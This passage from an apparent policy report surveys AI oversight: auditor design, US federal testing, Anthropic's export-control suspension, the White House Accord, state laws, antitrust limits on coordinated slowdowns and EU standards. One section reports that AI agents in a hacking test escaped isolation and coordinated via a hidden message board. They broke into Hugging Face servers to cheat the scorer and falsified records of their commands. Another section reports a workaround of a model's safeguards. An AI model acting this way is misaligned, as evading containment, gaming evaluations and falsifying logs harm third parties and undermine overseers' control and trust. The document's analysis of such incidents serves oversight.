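| Who appoints the auditor? | The regulator, or a random draw from qualified auditors | Gujarat trial |
| Who pays? | A common fund, at a rate that covers honest work | Gujarat trial |
| What access does the auditor have? | Unannounced visits, with access to products, records and staff | PIP |
| Which criteria apply? | Tests of the product as well as its paperwork, and a fresh review of new features | PIP, 737 MAX |
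| Who receives the findings? | The regulator, in full, with a version for the public | 737 MAX, Gujarat after 2015 |
| Who audits the auditor? | A separate body that repeats some of the checks and can impose penalties | Enron, Gujarat trial |
| Who can act? | An authority with enough staff and penalties for small breaches as well as large ones | Gujarat trial and after |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows and for repeating some of the auditor's checks, because the Gujarat trial tested those changes, though only in combination. The evidence for the other arrangements comes mainly from individual failures, which show where a system was weak but not how well the remedy works.

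Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could measure smoke and waste water, but few people outside Boeing could have assessed MCAS without months of study. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to a client for more than a year when the client's business takes a long time to learn. If only the firm's own engineers have the knowledge, the regulator can choose which of them do the checking, hear from them directly, and have its own staff check the newest and most dangerous features.

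## Who now oversees frontier AI in the United States?

The companies that build frontier AI in the United States still do most of the oversight themselves. Federal agencies test some models before release if the developer agrees, and a few states have passed laws on safety plans and incident reports. As of October 2026, Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the Trump administration has relied mainly on executive orders and voluntary pledges.

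### The companies' own limits

A developer's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models, such as breaking into computers, and the safeguards it will put in place before releasing a model that has them. The developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. In August 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also decided which safeguards would make Astra safe enough to sell, and began releasing it in September.

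Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version of its framework that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies are each training a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. If only one pauses, the total risk falls from about 3 per cent to about 2 per cent, and its customers may move to a less careful rival. But a pledge that applies only to a company well ahead gives no protection when several companies are level, which is when each has the most reason to hurry.

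### Federal testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which also has to write the DNA screening standards. CAISI tests frontier models and their safeguards by agreement with the developers, but it cannot order a company to withhold a model.

The administration had quietly arranged voluntary national security tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. President Trump made the practice more formal on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directed officials to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other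 partners, and may work with officials to choose which partners get it early. These provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that although the framework was unclassified, the government would not necessarily broadcast it to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at an August meeting agreed to the arrangement. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), companies that were not invited did not know what was in the framework.

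Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. There is less reason to withhold the rules on access and confidentiality, which other developers would need to see before deciding whether to take part. The threshold is also based only on cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon might never reach it.

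### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, which went to the public, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and that the government learned of their report.

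On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

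The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

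Both grounds required a broad reading of the rules. The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, separate from its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. It used a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

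The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration attack. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government published no evidence to check its claims against. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

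The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear what changes had satisfied the department. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers.

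The suspension gave the voluntary system some force, because developers now know that officials can take a model off the market within hours. But the system resembles the regulator that Ayres and Braithwaite considered weak, one with a drastic penalty and no smaller ones. A company also cannot easily avoid a penalty if it doesn't know what would trigger it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth unprecedented and warned that private, one-off directives leave industry and the public uninformed. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

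Export law is also an awkward tool for product safety. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the same flaw.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A more serious failure followed in July, before any release, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, AI systems that take actions on a computer without constant human direction. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents left messages for one another in a shared system for installing software and found a way online. On 11 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to cheat on the test.

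Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also hired outside forensic experts and notified law enforcement, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. OpenAI received its first relevant alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in. By then, agents were also attacking OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

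OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to intervene. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand why this activity mattered. They rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had created another board.

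Private companies therefore made the discovery. The new federal review could hardly have helped, because officials were still writing the framework and OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

OpenAI investigated with help from advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company. It also let three researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

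The researchers also found that agents had learned to falsify records of the commands they ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained falsifications, all small. This is worrying for any future inspector, because transcripts are among the main evidence of what an agent did.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's repairs, the earlier incidents during training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. They could describe the attack in detail but could not trace its causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a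 thorough inquiry would require running the models, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An unpaid investigator may be lenient if the company can refuse access next time, just as an auditor may be lenient to keep a client.

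Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders more regular access through embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator already at OpenAI in May might have understood the message board's significance before July. But the companies can withdraw these pledges. Boeing's certification unit also worked inside the company, and it did not give the regulator a full understanding of MCAS.

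### The White House Accord

The intrusion increased demand for a wider agreement. On 4 September legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on leading AI companies to establish an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

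1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

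The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Officials and the companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December, CNA reported. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and should announce by then how it will introduce the controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

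The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies have also stressed the need for audit standards, but it is easier to set a date for hiring an auditor than to decide what the auditor should test. Each company chooses its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. The findings go to directors, who can dismiss an executive for ignoring them. But directors answer to shareholders, and the Accord does not require them to share the findings with the public or a regulator.

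Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that six companies have promised outside audits that no federal law requires. Companies can change these commitments faster than Congress can amend a statute, and their engineers know the models best. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI voluntarily quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs.

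The main criticism is that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. The voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023 did not prevent the intrusions of 2026. By asking companies to police themselves, Trump has also weakened the shadow of hierarchy, the threat of a law if companies do too little. Some signatories want more than the Accord provides. Anthropic wrote in June that strong regulation should apply the same rules to every frontier developer. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small rivals, so their support is partly self-interested, but that support is hard to reconcile with the claim that self-policing is enough.

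Meeting regularly to set shared standards may also expose the companies to competition claims. Plaintiffs have already sued over claims that the companies coordinated to slow AI development.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

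The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks. The law resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency approves each company's rules. California can punish a developer for breaking the commitments in its current framework, but the developer can weaken those commitments without the state's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

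Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the state is enforcing the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Under the statute, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to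 provoke it. Agents that falsified their own records might fit that clause, but lawyers could argue that they were in such a test or that the added risk was too small. LawAI, a legal think tank, considered it far from clear whether the intrusion was reportable under California's law or the similar ones in New York and Illinois.

A reporting law that may not cover an attack by 700 AI agents on another company defines incidents too narrowly. Regulators learn most from failures that come before a disaster, and this one was very informative. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, which it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

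One useful provision of the law requires large developers to send the emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. But these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, so a campaign group could not uncover a failure by requesting them, the way the Sunshine Project did at Texas A&M.

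In the autumn of 2026 California added two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the legislation creates a process to validate auditors. Validation can keep incompetent firms out of the market, but a competent auditor may still be lenient with a client.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, it requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires this too, and adds outside safety audits from 2028. Until then, outside audits will depend largely on the Accord and on developers choosing to invite auditors. Congress could also override state laws. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would partly do so.

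### Who does what in December 2026

Nuclear utilities must share the cost of one another's accidents, but no state or federal scheme requires this of frontier AI developers. A victim would have to sue and prove what caused the harm, which could be difficult if most of the evidence were in the developer's records. Hugging Face, by contrast, was able to trace its intruder with OpenAI's help.

| Function | Who performs it | What nobody does |
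|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Developers, in their own frameworks; the NSA decides which models qualify for federal review | Set a public limit on the risk a model may pose |
| Writing technical rules | Developers, partly through the Frontier Model Forum | Write binding technical standards for frontier models |
| Checking compliance | Developers; CAISI and other federal testers by agreement; researchers by invitation; auditors under the Accord, due by 31 December | Inspect unreleased models without the developer's consent |
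| Punishing breaches | California's attorney general, under SB 53; the Commerce Department, through export controls | Penalise a company for breaking the Accord |
| Sharing incident information | Developers, to California's emergency office for the gravest incidents and voluntarily for the rest | Collect and publish reports of all serious failures |
| Paying for harm | The developer or its insurer, usually after a lawsuit | Guarantee payment when losses exceed the developer's means |

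## Can AI firms agree on safety limits without breaking competition law?

The White House Accord commits six competing companies to meet regularly and set standards together. Some of their executives want to go further and slow the development of frontier AI. But American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and in September 2026 four customers sued over such an agreement, which they say AI companies had already made.

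### Why each company waits for the other

In this invented example, two companies each earn $10 billion a year if they develop AI at the same pace, whether fast or slow. If only one races, it earns $12 billion and its slower rival earns $6 billion. Racing also makes accidents more likely. Each company that races raises its own expected costs by $3 billion a year and its rival's by the same amount. The table shows what a company earns after those costs.

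| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Company races | $9 billion | $4 billion |

Each company would slow down if its rival did, but neither will do it alone. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, it slows down too when

10q + 3(1 − q) > 9q + 4(1 − q)

which requires *q* to be more than one-half. Two companies that distrust each other will therefore both race and earn $4 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion.

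An agreement could give each company enough confidence that the other will go slow. That confidence would not be enough if accidents cost less, say $1.5 billion per racing company. A company would then earn $10.5 billion by racing against a slow rival, so each would want to break the agreement, and they would need inspections and penalties to enforce it.

When AI firms agree on safety limits, customers get slower improvements than competition would have given them. Two companies with no interest in safety could sign the same agreement just to save money on research, and a court might struggle to distinguish it from a sincere one.

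### From a staff letter to a lawsuit

In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of AI progress, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. Amodei did not think the government had to join the companies' discussions, but he wanted it to grant a "narrow waiver" from competition law so that rivals could discuss some safety matters.

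His rivals replied publicly the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

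Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models. They treat the executives' public replies as acceptance of Amodei's proposal, and cite the July statement and earlier meetings as evidence that the companies had begun coordinating before he made it. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription since 12 September.

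The subscribers say they are paying the same price for a product that will improve more slowly, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a subscription is worth $2 a month less than it would have been without the slowdown. Ten million subscribers would lose $240 million a year, and the law would triple that to $720 million. Each defendant could be liable for the whole sum, including its rivals' shares.

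According to the news site Arab48, the plaintiffs also want a court order that would bar joint limits on the pace of development, computing power, training and release dates, but would let each company take its own safety measures.

The case is still at an early stage. According to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, but in November the judge refused to let it separate. That decision did not settle whether the alleged agreement was illegal. The court had scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

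### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal without studying their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show first that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

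An agreement to innovate more slowly can also fall under the Act. In 1969 the Justice Department sued four American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Amodei wants to make AI safer, while the alleged pact kept cars dirty, but in both cases rivals would stop competing to improve a product.

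His purpose may not help much in court, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The majority reasoned that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would in effect repeal the Sherman Act. It said that an industry that thinks competition is too dangerous must take its case to Congress.

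Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but worried that the majority had defined the rule of reason too narrowly, because some professional rules may limit competition and still be valuable. A court that shared his concern might be more lenient towards AI companies. Arguing that an AI accident might kill bystanders would do little to distinguish their case, because a collapsing bridge might kill bystanders too.

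The decision leaves more room for agreement on safety tests than on speed. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test can help them compare products and choose the better ones. If rivals agreed to release a model only after it had failed to escape from a standard test environment, a company with better security engineers could still pass sooner and sell more. A joint limit on computing power would remove much of that advantage. But the safety test could be unlawful if the companies designed it to keep out a smaller competitor.

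The plaintiffs must also prove that the companies agreed. A company may lawfully watch its rivals and independently decide to copy them. Appeals courts have differed on when to infer an agreement from indirect evidence. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts a July 2026 ruling, which revived a lawsuit over software that Atlantic City casinos used to set room rates, with a 2025 ruling against a similar lawsuit over Las Vegas hotels. The Las Vegas ruling may encourage the AI companies because it came from the appeals court that covers California, though the AI plaintiffs can point to executives who publicly endorsed a rival's plan.

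Altman's reply shows how hard the question will be to answer. He agreed that the industry needed to slow down, but his specific promise was to give independent evaluators access to OpenAI, which does not limit how fast the company trains models. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down before Amodei's essay appeared, having delayed training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Harm may be even harder to prove. In a separate case, consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. A federal judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers will have to show what models they would have had without the alleged agreement, and they concede that its effects on products have not appeared yet.

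### Which routes are lawful?

A company can slow down by itself, and the plaintiffs do not object to that. It can also publish its policy, which may reassure rivals enough for them to slow down too. In the two-company example, a credible announcement could work without any agreement. But a public promise to slow down *if* competitors do looks more like an offer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war. The FTC acted even though the rival had not accepted the invitation.

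Companies can also share safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats from misuse and dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is low if one company tells the others how its AI agents escaped from a test. The risk rises if they exchange training schedules or release dates, because they could use those to coordinate a slowdown without a signed agreement.

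Agency guidance supports this distinction. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that competition law should not stop companies from sharing genuine cybersecurity information, and several antitrust experts cited that statement in arguing against Amodei's request for a waiver. They were probably right about warnings and test results, but the statement did not cover a joint decision to develop products more slowly. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer makes a government lawsuit unlikely, though customers could still sue. The president's signature on the Accord does not protect the companies' meetings either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices by showing that officials had known and tacitly approved.

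Congress has given standards bodies limited protection from antitrust claims. Under a 2004 law, courts must judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the authorities in advance pays only actual damages if it loses a case. To qualify, a body must use open and balanced procedures, hear appeals and decide by consensus. The law reduces the risk that *Hydrolevel* created for standards bodies, but it expressly excludes the companies that take part. An older provision gives similar protection to joint research, which could cover work on AI safety. It generally does not cover agreements that restrict what the partners research elsewhere, so it would be little help to firms that want to agree on a slowdown.

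Rivals may also lobby the government together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways could jointly campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. AI companies can likewise ask Congress to limit training, even if the limit would benefit them commercially. But their campaign would not protect an agreement to impose the limit on themselves before Congress acts, and *Allied Tube* shows that lobbying a private standards body may not be protected either.

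The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to the waiver Amodei wants. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The Attorney General must first consult the FTC's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials also supervise the companies' meetings. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the covid-19 pandemic. The aim then was to deliver more masks and gowns quickly. For an AI agreement, the government would have to explain why producing less AI, or producing it later, served national defence.

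Congress could instead pass an exemption for AI. It did something similar in 2006 for companies developing drugs and vaccines against pandemics and biological attacks, with officials present at the meetings. Or it could set the safety limits itself, so the companies would not need an agreement. In the two-company example, a penalty of slightly more than $1 billion for racing would make each company slow down even if it expected its rival to race. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require risk management and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

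### Who should decide to slow down?

The plaintiffs argue that companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not dispute that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, because elected officials would then decide.

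Smaller companies have a more immediate complaint, that a slowdown designed by the leaders could protect their lead, especially if it comes with rules that new companies cannot afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. On 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, similarly said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He has since become one of the four officials leading the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy.

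The obvious reply is that public authorities have not acted. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who is investigating OpenAI, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

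This is a fair criticism of Congress but a poor legal defence, because the court ruled against the engineers' society without asking whether anyone else was protecting the public. Official inaction also doesn't make executives better judges of how much risk other people should bear. Trump has told the companies to police themselves, while his officials oppose the exemption that would let them agree to slow down together without legal risk. Each company can still slow down alone, but in the example that choice earned $3 billion, less than any other.

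## How do the European Union and China divide the work on AI?

American developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk their models may pose. The European Union and China both have binding rules for AI, but their governments don't write every detail. The EU has one arrangement for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and another for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. In China, a regulator controls who may offer a chatbot to the public, and a state-supervised committee writes the tests.

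### From the AI Act to a product on sale

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has two categories of high-risk system. The first covers products that EU law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component in them. The second covers listed uses, including hiring, education, policing and border control. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would include in the first category software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, even if its maker thinks of it as an energy saver, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide.

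For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the process has five steps:

1. The Act sets broad requirements. The software must be appropriately accurate, for instance, and the company must check its data for bias.
2. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards.
3. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, writes the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts and vote on the drafts.
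4. The Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity.
5. The company assesses its own software, declares that it complies and puts it on sale.

Some systems need an outside assessor at the last step. A company selling facial recognition software must hire a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment, which for many medical devices means a notified body like the one that failed to detect the fraud at PIP. But hiring software can go on sale without an outside check, so a lot depends on what the standard requires of the company.

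### Late standards, then a later law

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the European Union shows that a new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start that month, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if JTC 21 had met the deadline.

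Officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

That October CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional shortcut. A draft normally goes out for public comment before the national bodies hold a formal vote. If the comment stage had a positive outcome, CEN and CENELEC would now skip the vote and leave the comments for the next edition. This saves time, but public comment is the main opportunity for people outside the committee to object, and companies may build products to the first edition before anyone has dealt with those objections.

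The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers the management system that companies must use to keep their AI products within the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, 15 months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal, and no second AI standard appears to have followed by then. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development, but the published documents include background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. Companies still had no harmonised standard for accuracy, human oversight or the quality of training data.

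In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have applied.

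The high-risk rules did not legally depend on the standards, but legislators concluded that complying without them would cost companies too much. Delays in a private committee therefore helped to postpone the rules by 16 months. The Act allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

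The postponement also gives companies a reason to sell early. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new start date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company with biased hiring software could therefore launch it in November 2027 and then avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

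### What a management standard does not test

JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can certify that the organisation does this. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. China has adopted the standard as a recommended national standard.

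The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act because the two define risk in fundamentally different ways and require management systems for different purposes. The ISO standard is built around an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and rights. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider how its AI affects people, but lets the organisation decide how much harm to accept.

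A company whose hiring software wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in 20 could record the problem, decide it is tolerable, put a manager in charge of monitoring it, and still keep its ISO certificate. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own procedures, but would not have to test the software.

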